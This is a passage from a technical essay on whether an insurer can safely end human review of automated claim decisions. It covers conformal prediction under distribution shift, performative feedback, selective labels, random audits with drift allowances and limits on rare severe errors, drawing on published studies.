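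Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aerofoils, with a 90% target. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test cases drawn in the same way as the calibration cases. When the team resampled the test cases to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%, and the correct weights raised it to 90.8%. Coverage with the weights varied more between runs than ordinary coverage had before the resampling, because the weighted results depended heavily on a few cases with large weights. By the usual rule of thumb, the insurer's 999 weighted claims give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones.

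The team knew the correct weights because it had created the change. The insurer would have to estimate them, which it can do from a large number of incoming claims without labelling any. But the repair also has two requirements that incoming claims cannot settle:

- The relation between inputs and answers must stay the same. After the mould ruling, the mix of claims is unchanged, so every weight is 1 and the method changes nothing.
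- Every kind of new claim must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. If the insurer starts to cover electric scooters, no weight on old claims can represent scooter claims.

In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the weighting to label shift, where some correct answers become more or less common but claims with a given answer look the same as before. This might happen if fraud became more common but fraudsters kept using the same tricks.

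*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to any joint distribution that has a density. The method pools the calibration cases and the new case without tracking which came last. Each case's weight is the summed probability density of every ordering that puts it last, divided by the sum for all orderings. With these weights, the usual coverage guarantee holds. If the cases are exchangeable, all orderings are equally likely, so the weights are equal.

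The method is impossible to use in its general form. It requires a calculation over every ordering of the cases, and for a thousand cases the number of orderings has 2,568 digits. The user also has to know the joint density of the claims and their answers, and an insurer that knew this could calculate the probability of each answer directly. Prinster and colleagues derive practical versions for systems that choose their own next data point, such as a program that proposes proteins to test, because the designers of these systems know how the inputs will change.

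### Adjusting the threshold as answers arrive

When changes are unknown and possibly large and abrupt, weighting no longer gives a useful guarantee. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that only a weaker guarantee remains, of coverage on average over the whole stream of cases.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, provide this with a rule that corrects itself after every case. Let αₜ be the error level used for case t, and let errₜ be 1 if the prediction set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The next error level is

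αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where γ is a step size. With α at 5% and γ at 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, a miss lowers the error level by 0.475 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. A correct set raises it by 0.025 points. The two effects balance when one set in 20 misses.

The guarantee holds because αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every answer, so it cannot miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty, so it always misses and αₜ falls. Adding up all the updates shows that the number of misses beyond 5% of cases equals the total fall in αₜ divided by γ. Because αₜ is bounded, the average excess shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate.

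For an insurer that starts at 5%, the share of misses among the first T claims is within 191/T of the target, which is within 19 percentage points after 1,000 claims and 0.2 points after 100,000. This holds for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive rule on the volatility of share prices, with a 90% target. With a fixed error level, coverage for Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, fell far below the target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive rule kept it close to 90%. They also replayed the 2020 US presidential election with about 3,000 counties reporting from east to west. The fixed method's coverage dropped each time the count moved into a new time zone, but the adaptive rule's did not.

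Both examples suit the method because the correct answer arrives soon after each prediction. Gibbs and Candès list answers that arrive late or in large batches as open problems. An insurer learns the correct answer to a claim only if an adjuster works it out or the claimant appeals, perhaps months later.

### An average can hide a bad month

The long-run guarantee gives no information about coverage at a particular time. A rule that ignored the claims could meet the guarantee by including every answer for 19 claims and no answer for the 20th.

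Suppose adjusters check 200 randomly chosen claims a month, and the insurer uses only those claims to update αₜ, which starts at 5% in January. For the first eleven months the claims are easy and the sets miss only 3% of them. That is below the target rate, so αₜ climbs to 27%. In December a storm brings harder claims, the sets miss 27% of them, and αₜ falls back to 5%.

The adjusters found 120 misses among the 2,400 claims they checked over the year, or exactly 5%. But if the checked claims were typical, the sets missed the correct answer on about 27,000 of the 100,000 claims in December, compared with 3,000 in each of the other months. The quiet months before the storm also added to December's misses by loosening the threshold.

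More feedback would prevent this. If the insurer learned the correct answer to every claim immediately, then by the same calculation there would be at most about 200 excess misses among the 100,000 claims in any month. But someone would have to work out every answer, which is the work the insurer wanted to avoid. A larger γ would also make the sets adjust faster, but they would grow and shrink more erratically.

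Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply a similar update directly to decisions, with no prediction sets. A setting λ controls how boldly the system acts. If ℓₜ is the loss from decision t, between 0 and 1, and ε is the limit on the average loss, the update is

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)

where η is the step size. Losses above the limit make the system more cautious and losses below it make the system bolder. The average loss then exceeds ε by at most a constant divided by the number of decisions, without any assumption about the distribution of the data.

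The theorem requires a safe setting, meaning some value of λ at or below which the average loss over a fixed number of steps stays within the limit, whatever happens. An insurer might use the setting that sends every claim to an adjuster, but this is safe only if the adjusters' own errors stay below the limit. The system must also observe the loss from each decision.

Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy area, using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. With the smallest step size they tried, the average was 3.3 metres, but the robot came within 0.61 metres of someone and the researchers counted a collision. With larger step sizes the robot avoided collisions, although the theorem did not guarantee this.

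A long-run average suits another of their simulations better, in which a factory robot picks items from a conveyor belt and may drop at most 5% of them. A dropped item does about as much harm on one day as on another, so a bad hour matters little if the rest of the week makes up for it. The same is true of the insurer's small overpayments, but not of claims wrongly refused after a hurricane, when many households need the money at once.

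### Why adaptation worked for some changes

Kotte compared fixed thresholds with adaptive updates for language models under three kinds of change. In the most severe, the system calibrated its threshold on one dataset and then worked on another. For example, it calibrated on finding names in news articles and then had to find names in social media posts. For these transfers, the limit on average loss among released outputs was 10%.

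| Change | Fixed threshold missed the target | Adaptive threshold missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Later part of the same dataset | 15 of 25 tests | 1 of 25 tests |
| Same dataset with more and more hard examples | 8% of tests, rising to 56% | Under 12% of tests |
| Different dataset | 14 of 16 transfers | 14 of 16 transfers |

Kotte tried seven step sizes, from 0.001 to 0.1, on the transfers between datasets, and 14 of 16 failed at each step size. The few successes involved systems that released almost nothing.

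Kotte attributes the difference to how often the models were wrong on the new data. When the data changes gradually, a threshold close to the old one still works, and small corrections are enough to reach it. In the transfers, releasing every output would have produced an average loss of 40% to 84%. By Kotte's formula for minimum escalation, any method that met the 10% limit would have had to withhold 33% to 82% of outputs.

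The adaptive rule also targets the wrong rate for this purpose. It counts a withheld output as zero loss, so it moves the average loss over all cases towards 10%, not the average loss among released outputs.

These results need some caution because the update rule printed in Kotte's paper moves in the wrong direction. After an error, it lowers the confidence required to release an output, whereas the rule of Gibbs and Candès makes the system more careful. The experiments may have used the printed version, since in half of the transfers the adaptive system released about 90% or more of its outputs even though its losses were four to seven times the limit. With a corrected rule, the system would release fewer outputs, but the rule would still steer the average loss over all cases towards 10%, so the loss among released outputs would remain too high. The same doubt applies to the improvements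 under gradual change, although the experiments by Gibbs and Candès support those independently.

Kotte also tested a monitor that releases outputs only while a running confidence bound on the loss stays below the limit. The loss stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers, and on easier data the monitor released between 65% and 97% of outputs. It needed the correct answer for every case, including those whose outputs it withheld.

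After a hurricane, the insurer should therefore measure its model's error rate on storm claims before adjusting any threshold. If the model alone gets 40% of them wrong, having adjusters decide 200 storm claims would be enough to estimate that rate to within about seven percentage points.

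## How ending review changes the data and removes the evidence

Ending review can change the claims, because claimants and repair shops respond to how the insurer decides. New cases may then no longer be exchangeable with the calibration cases, contrary to premise 4. Ending review also stops the supply of correct answers, so the insurer may not notice the change.

### How decisions change the data

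Suppose the insurer starts paying windscreen claims of up to $400 without review. After a few months, repair shops notice that nobody questions an invoice for $390, and some shops that used to charge $300 raise their prices. The new invoices look just like honest ones from more expensive shops, so the model gives "pay in full" a high probability and the system pays. The calibration set contains few inflated invoices because it was collected when shops still expected an adjuster to read them.

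This is performative feedback, a distribution shift caused by the system's own decisions. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea back almost a century, to work on economic forecasting, where a published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the current mathematical framework in 2020.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, use this framework to study coverage. Each predictor f leads to its own distribution of cases, D(f). The sensitivity L limits how much the distribution can change when the predictor changes:

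distance between D(f) and D(g) ≤ L × distance between f and g

The distance between distributions is again the total variation distance.

The paper's example is a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score, between 0 and 1, reaches a cut-off. A loan changes the borrower's chance of default, which may fall because they have more cash or rise because they have more debt. If the bank lowers its cut-off from 0.6 to 0.5, only applicants with scores between those values get a different decision, so only their chance of default changes.

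Suppose 10% of applicants fall in that band and a loan changes their chance of default by 20 percentage points. Moving the cut-off by 0.1 then shifts the distribution by at most 2 points, and if scores are equally dense everywhere, L is 0.2. If half of applicants fall in the band, the distribution can shift by 10 points and L is 1. In general, L is the effect of a loan multiplied by the highest density of scores.

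### The threshold at L = 1

A bank usually retrains its model on recent data, which changes its decisions and therefore the next batch of data. This process may settle at an equilibrium, where retraining the model on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. Mahrous and Di Pietro look for prediction sets with the promised coverage at that equilibrium.

If L is 1 or more, provably no procedure with a finite amount of data can guarantee this in every environment with that sensitivity, unless it uses sets that contain every possible answer.

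The proof uses two environments that are very hard to tell apart. In the insurer's case, claimants might pad their claims when they expect the insurer to suspect padding, so the true share of padded claims would follow the share that the model predicts. The true share is always 0.1 percentage points above the prediction in one environment and 0.1 points below it in the other. If the model predicts 30%, the insurer would need hundreds of thousands of labelled claims to tell 30.1% from 29.9%.

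But each retraining raises the prediction a little in the first environment, until nearly every claim is padded, and lowers it a little in the second, until almost none are. At equilibrium, the only useful prediction set is "padded" in the first environment and "honest" in the second. However many labelled claims the insurer collects, some pairs of environments will differ too little for it to tell them apart. A procedure must therefore include both answers in its prediction set or risk giving the wrong one.

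This is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee that holds in every environment with an L of 1 or more, but a particular bank with an L of 1.5 might still reach a stable cut-off and have good coverage there.

The threshold of 1 also depends on the predictor's scale. In the proof, the predictor is a probability, so an L of 1 means that raising the prediction by one point can raise the true rate by as much as one point. If the bank in the lending example measured credit scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, its L would be 100 times smaller, even though its applicants' behavior hadn't changed. An insurer therefore can't compute L on any convenient scale and take a value below 1 as reassurance.

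When L is below 1, the feedback dies out, but it magnifies errors first. Suppose L is 0.5 and an estimate is one point too high. The higher prediction raises the true rate by half a point, which raises the next prediction by half a point. That raises the true rate by another quarter point, and so on, with the total error approaching two points. In general, feedback multiplies an error by 1/(1−L).

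To be as accurate as it would be without feedback, the insurer has to shrink its initial error to 1−L times its original size. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the data needed grow as 1/(1−L)². The insurer needs 4 times as much data when L is 0.5 and 100 times as much when L is 0.9.

These multiples also describe the worst case and leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated how much data their own method needed to bring coverage within two points of its target, with L between 0 and 0.7. Their fitted line implies about 200 cases without feedback and 525 when L is 0.5, or 2.6 times as many.

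Their method retrains the model several times, each time on fresh labelled cases collected under the latest version. It then averages the later versions and calibrates the result on one more fresh batch. They tested it on real credit data with simulated manipulation by applicants. As manipulation increased, coverage from a threshold based on historical data fell well below the 90% target, while their method stayed close to the target by producing wider intervals.

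Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from pilot deployments, but a short pilot could easily give too low a figure, because repair shops may need months to learn which invoices nobody reads. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) also treats estimating the sensitivity as a key step towards valid confidence regions. If L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend limiting how strongly the predictor affects decisions, since more data can't restore the guarantee.

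### Reducing review in small steps

In Mahrous and Di Pietro's work, behaviour depends on the predictor, but in the insurer's case it may depend more on the threshold that determines which claims go unreviewed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) study dependence on the threshold in *Performative Risk Control* and obtain a positive result.

Their example is a lender that approves an application automatically if the predicted risk of serious default is low enough, and otherwise sends it to a person. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how cautious the system is. At 1, every application goes to a person, so the system can't make an automatic error. The method works as follows:

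1. Start with λ at 1.
2. Collect fresh labelled cases under the current setting.
3. For each lower setting, calculate the loss that these cases would have had. Add a margin for sampling error and a guard against changes in behaviour, which is a number τ multiplied by the size of the step.
4. Move to the lowest setting for which the total is at most α, then return to step 2. Stop when the steps become very small.

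For example, suppose the insurer has a limit of 5%, a sampling margin of one point, and τ at 0.1, and currently uses a setting of 0.8. At 0.7, the loss on the fresh cases would be 2.5%. The sampling margin and the guard each add one point, for a total of 4.5%, so the insurer can move there. At 0.6, the loss would be 3.5%. The margin adds one point and the guard adds two, for a total of 6.5%, which is over the limit. After using 0.7 for a while and seeing how claimants respond, the insurer can consider 0.6 again with new data.

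The method guarantees, at a confidence level chosen in advance, that the expected loss stays within the limit at every setting along the way, even after counting the setting's effect on behaviour. The expected loss at the final setting also comes within a chosen distance of the limit, so that setting is not needlessly strict.

This assumes that the loss changes continuously with the setting and never rises as the system becomes more cautious, and that the labelled cases in each round are independent draws from the current distribution. Most importantly, it assumes that τ is at least as large as the true sensitivity, which is how fast the distribution of losses changes as λ changes. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this sensitivity is usually unknown and suggest using knowledge of the application to choose a high enough τ. If the sampling margin and the guard leave no room under the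 limit, the method may return only the initial setting, in which a person reviews everything.

The method was tested on data about real borrowers, with 2,000 labelled cases in each round. In the simulation, applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if this was enough to get them approved. The sensitivity was at most 1.38, and the method kept the loss within its limit whenever τ was 1.38 or higher. It also did so at some lower values, such as 0.5 and 1.

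This sensitivity above 1 is consistent with the impossibility result because the two numbers measure different things. Li, Chen and colleagues also allow the method to return to full review, which is similar to allowing a prediction set that contains every answer.

The test was less strict than an insurer would need. The limit allowed up to 30% of all applications to come from people who were automatically approved and would later default. Because the team had balanced the data so that half of the applicants defaulted, approving everyone would have produced a loss of only 50%. The team could also check the sensitivity because it had written the rule for how applicants respond.

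Step 2 raises another problem, because the lender can't calculate the loss at a lower setting without knowing whether the applicants it currently sends to a reviewer would default. If the reviewer refuses a loan, the lender doesn't find out whether that applicant would have defaulted.

### How the labels disappear

Statisticians use the term selective labels for data in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. The lender sees repayments only from people who received a loan. The insurer, by contrast, gets an adjuster's answer for all 100,000 claims a month while adjusters review everything. If the system automates 80,000 of them, the insurer gets answers only for the 20,000 that the model found difficult.

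Complaints fill only part of this gap, because claimants who are paid too little may appeal, but those who are paid too much rarely report it. An increase in inflated windscreen invoices, for example, would produce no complaints.

The insurer could try to estimate errors in automated claims from reviewed claims that look similar. But *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a person whose decisions determine which outcomes are observed, such as a judge, may know things that aren't in the data. An adjuster might review a claim because the caller sounded evasive. That claim can then be much more likely to be fraudulent than an automated claim that looks identical in the database.

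More data of the same kind does not help. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) illustrates this with an extreme example in which only 25% of cases have labels, and half of those labels are "yes". One model always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", so each is wrong on half of the labelled cases. If every hidden label is "yes", the first model is wrong on 12.5% of all cases and the second on 87.5%. If every hidden label is "no", the figures are reversed. The records are the same in both situations, so even a billion cases would not show which model is better.

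Mansouri assumes a limit on how much the odds of an outcome can differ between labelled and unlabelled cases that look the same. Suppose the system would be wrong on 5% of reviewed claims of some type, and the odds of an error on unreviewed claims of that type are between half and twice as high. The error rate among the unreviewed claims is then between 2.6% and 9.5%. The limit has to come from outside the data, for example from expert knowledge or additional labels.

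Retraining can make the problem worse if the insurer stores automatic payments as correct answers and trains its next model on them. The model will learn to repeat those payments and will appear almost perfect. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* reports that such feedback loops occur in predictive policing and recommendation systems, and cites evidence that fresh real data can stabilise them.

Labels can also arrive late. A bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only after a dispute or an investigation, so the label reflects how the system performed when the payment was made.

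### Two worlds with the same records

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies systems that approve a transaction, block it, or send it to an analyst. It proves that past records alone can't establish the current error rate of the automated decisions.

At any moment, the organisation knows the details and scores of all cases so far, which of them it has audited, and every label that has arrived, but it doesn't yet know the correct answers for today's automated cases. Today's automated decisions could all be right or all be wrong, and the records up to this moment would be the same. Any rule that relies on these records would therefore automate the same cases either way. If the decisions were all wrong, a certificate that limits today's error rate to 5% would be false, no matter how many past audits supported it.

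Although the second world is far-fetched, the proposition shows that any guarantee about current errors requires an assumption about how quickly the correct answers can change. Exchangeability is a particularly strong assumption of this kind because it allows no change at all. Adaptive conformal inference needs no such assumption, but only because its guarantee covers a long-run average instead of today's cases. The proposition doesn't show that automation is unsafe.

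A human reviewer's past record doesn't prove that today's decisions are right either. But a reviewer who reads today's cases might notice that a dozen invoices are all for $390, and without review nobody has that chance.

### Random audits with an allowance for age

Deng's remedy is to keep checking a random sample of cases and to trust the results less as they get older. At the start of each period, such as a day, the organisation does the following:

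1. It selects cases for audit at random, with the same known probability for each, such as 10%. Some of them are cases that the system would otherwise handle alone.
2. It uses only the audit results that have already arrived.
3. For each possible threshold, it counts the audits and errors in a recent window of time and calculates the average age of the results. It must choose the window before looking at the errors.
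4. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the past error rate and adds an age allowance, which is the average age multiplied by an assumed maximum drift per period. The threshold passes if the total is within the error limit.
5. It uses the threshold that automates the most cases among those that pass. If none passes, it stops automating that type of decision.
6. If the rules for approving and blocking overlap, it keeps automatic approval and turns off automatic blocking.
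7. It sends all remaining cases to people and counts the audits as part of their workload.

If drift is no faster than assumed and the audits are properly random, the method has at most a preset chance of ever approving a threshold whose current error rate exceeds the limit. If drift is faster than assumed, the error rate can exceed the limit by at most the difference between the actual and assumed drift rates, multiplied by the average age of the evidence.

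One of Deng's records shows the calculation for a day of online payments, with a limit of 2% on fraud among approved payments. The system had results from 6,643 audits, averaging about 15 days old, which had found 85 fraudulent payments. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, so the threshold passed with no allowance for the audits' age. The system approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments by itself. Analysts handled the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) turned out to be fraudulent.

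But the threshold passed by less than 0.1 percentage points. If Deng had assumed fraud could rise by 0.01 points a day, the age allowance would have been 0.15 points and the threshold would have failed. A more cautious threshold might still have passed.

Old evidence also increases the number of audits needed. Suppose the insurer has a 5% limit, wants 90% confidence in a single test, and finds no errors. Without an age allowance, 45 audits are enough. An allowance of 2.5 points raises this to 91, and an allowance of 4 points raises it to 230. If the allowance reaches 5 points, no number of old audits is enough. The insurer can't solve the problem just by keeping more history, because that provides more audits but also raises their average age.

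### What happened on four datasets

Deng tested the method on past online payments, card transactions and Bitcoin transactions, and on synthetic applications for bank accounts. The limit on fraud among approved cases was 0.1% for card transactions and 2% for the rest. Each column of the table gives the average automation rate for one assumed level of drift per period, with drift measured as a percentage of the error limit. With a limit of 2%, for example, drift of 2.5% means the error rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points per period.

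| Dataset (length of a period) | No drift | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (day) | 84.4% | 71.1% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Card transactions (hour) | 67.4% | 56.5% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Bitcoin transactions (time step) | 81.3% | 77.9% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Account applications (month) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

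The periods differ in length, so the rows are not directly comparable. But in the first three datasets, the automation rate depends heavily on a number the organisation has to assume. The figures of 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% hold only if nothing changes while the evidence ages.

Deng also measured the harm from assuming too little drift, using simulated thresholds whose true error rate was slightly above the limit. When the allowance for drift matched the true drift, the method wrongly approved these thresholds in at most 4.06% of runs. With half the necessary allowance, this rose to as much as 60.59%, and with no allowance to 99.96%. Too large an allowance is safe, but the method then approves fewer acceptable thresholds. At 1.5 times the true drift, it approved them in only 1.2% of runs, compared with 29.5% when the allowance was correct.

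Deng could not get a useful value for the drift from earlier audits. The typical upper bound for a single period was between 8 and 16 times the entire error limit, because the audits were sparse, not because fraud was changing that fast. The organisation therefore has to choose the drift rate by judgement, as it must choose τ in the method of Li, Chen and colleagues and the limit on hidden differences in Mansouri's.

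Deng used the account applications as a stress test, specifying in advance that automation should fall to zero when assumed drift reached 10% of the limit. The test failed in all ten runs, with an average automation rate of 99.2%. This was partly because only about 1.3% of the applications in the test period were fraudulent, so the system could have approved every one and stayed within the 2% limit. In the other three datasets, approving everything would have broken the limit. The method followed its formula, but the expectation that 10% drift would always trigger a return to review was wrong. Deng concludes that the trigger has to depend on the evidence for each threshold.

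The audits and delays were all simulated, and each audit revealed the dataset's own label. Real auditors make mistakes, and real fraudsters may adapt to what the system approves. The error limits are also measured in cases, not money lost.

### How much auditing is enough

An audit of an automated case costs as much as any other review, so too much auditing defeats the purpose of automation. Too little auditing leaves the organisation without enough evidence to automate. For online payments with labels that arrived three days late, Deng found the lowest total workload at an audit rate of 10%:

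| Share of cases audited | Share of cases that a person reviews |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With immediate labels, the best rate for the other two sets of transactions was 20%. At that rate, people reviewed 28.4% of card transactions and 39.8% of Bitcoin transactions. The best rate depends on the number of cases, the error limit and the delay, so an insurer can't simply copy one of these figures.

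Delays in receiving labels reduce automation even if the organisation audits the same number of cases. With 20% of Bitcoin transactions audited, the automation rate fell from 75.3% with immediate labels to 42.4% when labels took seven time steps to arrive.

The value of an audit also depends on which cases are chosen. In a test on loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them. Recovering the most informative ones removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about large losses, compared with 16% for a random choice. This comparison understates the value of random audits, because Mansouri calculated as if the audits gave no information about the cases that stayed hidden. A random sample is representative, so an insurer can use it to estimate the error rate among the claims it did not audit.

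Targeted audits are still useful for finding suspected problems, such as a cluster of similar invoices. The insurer has to keep those results separate from the random audits or weight them correctly, because the error rate among suspicious claims is a poor estimate of the rate among ordinary ones.

### Learning only from released outputs

Kotte considers a system that learns whether an output was right only if it released that output. Under arbitrary shift, such a system can guarantee that its running error rate always stays below a limit only by releasing nothing. In the proof, an adversary makes the first released output wrong, which the system could not have predicted, so the error rate at that point is 100%.

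The proof does not show that limited feedback causes the failure, because the adversary could make a system fail in the same way even if it learned the correct answer for every past case.

Kotte's experiments compared monitors that received different amounts of feedback in 16 transfers between datasets. One monitor received the correct answer for every output and stayed within its limit in all 16 transfers by releasing almost nothing. Full feedback allowed it to detect that the models were too inaccurate for the new data. Another monitor received correct answers only for released outputs and exceeded the limit in 14 transfers.

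Without audits, the insurer is worse off than Kotte's system. It learns the correct answers for claims it sends to adjusters but not for those it pays automatically, so it can't even use an error in an automatic payment as a warning.

### Which reviews can end

The insurer can estimate how often the system goes wrong by auditing a random sample of automated claims. Suppose it automates 80,000 claims a month and adjusters audit 1,000 of them. If they find 30 errors, the insurer can be 90% confident that the true error rate was below about 3.8%. The rate could then have risen by about 1.2 points since the audited claims came in and still be within a 5% limit. Adjusters would handle 21,000 claims a month (the 1,000 audited and the 20,000 that the system escalates) instead of 100,000.

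Those 1,000 audits have to continue for as long as the automation does, even after a year of good results, because those results become less informative about current claims each month. The audits also have to be unpredictable. If the insurer audited only claims above $1,000, repair shops could learn to stay below that amount. The audits need to be thorough enough to find errors that the claim file doesn't reveal. An adjuster might have to call other shops and compare prices to recognise an inflated windscreen invoice.

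Small groups need a higher audit rate. If the system automates 2,000 claims a month from owners of mobile homes, a random sample of 1,000 from all automated claims would include only about 25 of theirs, fewer than the 45 error-free checks that a 5% limit requires. The insurer would have to audit more of these claims or keep reviewing all of them.

The insurer can also end review in stages, as Li, Chen and colleagues propose. It might start with the claims that are easiest for the model, wait long enough for claimants and repair shops to respond, and extend automation only if new audits support it. The audited claims arrive after each change, so they include any inflated invoices that the change has encouraged.

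Finally, the insurer needs enough adjusters to take claims back when evidence becomes too scarce. The average workload is a poor guide to that number. In Deng's card data, people had to review about 35% of transactions in a typical hour, but all of them in at least one hour in 20.

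## Rare and severe errors

Premise 5 is that even the severe losses are acceptable at the chosen error level. A coverage guarantee cannot support this premise, because every miss counts equally toward the error rate, however severe the loss.

Suppose the insurer also sells health cover and is choosing between two models. For simplicity, each model would decide all 100,000 claims a month without escalating any, and would get 5% of them wrong. One makes 5,000 overpayments of $100. The other makes 4,980 overpayments of $100 and wrongly refuses urgent treatment to 20 people. A random calibration set of 999 claims would have about an 82% chance of containing none of the wrongful refusals, in which case the insurer would see no difference between the models.

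Real fraud data show a similar gap between the number of errors and their cost. Deng divided the fraudulent share of approved money by the fraudulent share of approved transactions. The ratio was 1.21 for online payments, 3.17 for card transactions and 0.043 for Bitcoin transactions. So even with a limit on the number of errors, the share of money lost can be three times the error rate or less than a twentieth of it. A few large payments can change this ratio substantially. The card figure is based on only about 13 approved frauds, judging by the published rates, and it fell to 1.12 when Deng capped the largest amounts and took logarithms. Deng recommends controlling the number of errors and their value separately.

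### Weighting errors by severity

Conformal risk control can distinguish the two models if the loss reflects the harm. Suppose the insurer counts an overpayment at its dollar amount and a wrongly refused urgent treatment at $100,000. The average loss is then $5 a claim for the overpaying model and about $25 for the refusing model, so only the overpaying model meets a limit of $20.

Someone has to choose these weights, and the choice can change how much a system may automate. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), which examines models that answer questions about medical images, sorts the types of question into three tiers of harm and compares equal weights with weights of 1, 3 and 9. On one dataset, with an error limit of 20%, the unequal weights roughly halved the share of the work that a perfectly chosen threshold could automate. On another dataset, the share rose slightly. Neither result is a guarantee,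 because certifying a harm-weighted error rate would require a different bound from the one in the paper.

In a weighted average, reducing small errors can also offset large ones. If the model that refuses urgent treatment stopped overpaying, its average loss would fall to $20 and meet the limit, but it would still refuse urgent treatment to 20 people a month.

*Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (2026) addresses this problem within a single patient's prescription. When a patient needs several drugs, averaging over all of them can hide one dangerous mismatch. The method therefore averages only each patient's most severe mismatches, or takes the single worst one. But conformal risk control then averages the result over patients, so many good prescriptions can still offset another patient's terrible one.

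Setting a separate limit for each kind of severe error prevents this trade. *CHOIR* (2026), a method for predicting injury severity in car crashes, can bound the probability that a crash is fatal but its prediction set omits that outcome, provided that the records do not understate injuries. This probability is calculated over all crashes, so the limit has to be far below the share of crashes that are fatal to ensure that few fatal crashes are missed.

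### What a large maximum loss costs

Conformal risk control includes a term B/(n+1), where B is the maximum loss and n is the number of calibration claims. The term is tiny for yes-or-no errors, but with B at $100,000 and 999 calibration claims it is $100, five times the insurer's $20 limit. No threshold can pass, even if the model makes no mistakes on those claims, so every claim goes to an adjuster.

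The table shows how many calibration claims the insurer would need before it could approve the overpaying model under the $20 limit, assuming the model's calibration loss equals its true average of $5.

| Largest possible loss on one claim | Calibration claims needed |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 66 |
| $10,000 | 666 |
| $100,000 | 6,666 |
| $1,000,000 | 66,666 |

Rescaling the losses doesn't make the guarantee stricter. *CHOIR* divides every cost by the largest one so that losses lie between 0 and 1, but converting back to dollars multiplies the limit by the same factor. If the largest cost is $100,000, a 1% limit on the rescaled loss allows an average loss of $1,000 a claim.

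Even 6,666 claims give weak protection against the refusing model. About 26% of random samples of that size contain no wrongful refusal, and with those samples the method would approve the model unchanged, with a true average loss of $25. This is consistent with the theorem because its limit applies to the average loss across calibration sets, and in most of the other samples the method becomes more cautious.

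The method can also be stricter than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, under some continuity conditions, the expected loss is at most 2B/(n+1) below the limit, and that this bound cannot be tightened in general. For 6,666 claims and a $100,000 maximum, the bound is $30, which is more than the limit itself. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, give a procedure that reduces this gap. In a test on image labels with 50 calibration cases and a 15% limit, ordinary conformal risk control had an average loss of 14.21%. Their procedure had an average loss of 14.95% and cut the average prediction set from 10.77 labels to 8.92. It still relies on a bound for the unseen loss.

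In practice that bound may be an estimate. In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) controlled the losses of a battery that buys and sells electricity. They set the maximum loss at 100 for full-size trades because no loss in their training and validation data had exceeded 100. But an unusual price spike could cause a larger loss.

The insurer has more control over B than a battery operator does. It can limit automation to payments of up to $1,000, which lowers the requirement to 66 claims. Capping the claim size does not cap the harm from a wrongful refusal, since going without a $400 treatment can leave someone disabled. For refusals, the insurer could let the system approve treatment but never refuse it, which would rule out wrongful automatic refusals without any calibration data.

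### Ruling out a rare failure

Where no such rule is available, the insurer has to show that the failure is rare. If it occurs with probability p on each claim, independently, then n claims contain no failure with probability (1−p)ⁿ. To conclude with confidence 1−δ that the true rate is below p, this probability has to be at most δ, and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1−p)

Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by ln(1−p) reverses the inequality. At 95% confidence the answer is close to 3/p:

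| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

These cases have to be representative. At 1,000 audits a month, the insurer needs two and a half years to audit 29,956 cases, and by then the oldest results are out of date.

Even if the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the rate to be ruled out, a sample of 29,956 cases has only a 22% chance of containing no failures. After one failure, the required sample rises to about 47,400 cases. Passing the test would still leave room for considerable harm, since a rate just under 1 in 10,000 means almost ten failures a month among 100,000 monthly claims.

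The same formula explains why a large B requires more claims. An average loss of $20 could come entirely from $100,000 losses on 1 claim in 5,000. To rule that out with 90% confidence for the calibration set in use, any method needs at least 11,512 claims, even if none of them has a loss.

In Deng's results, tightening the limit on fraud among approved transactions from 2% to 0.1% cut the automation rate from 84.4% to zero for online payments and from 81.3% to 3.4% for Bitcoin transactions. These results include no allowance for drift.

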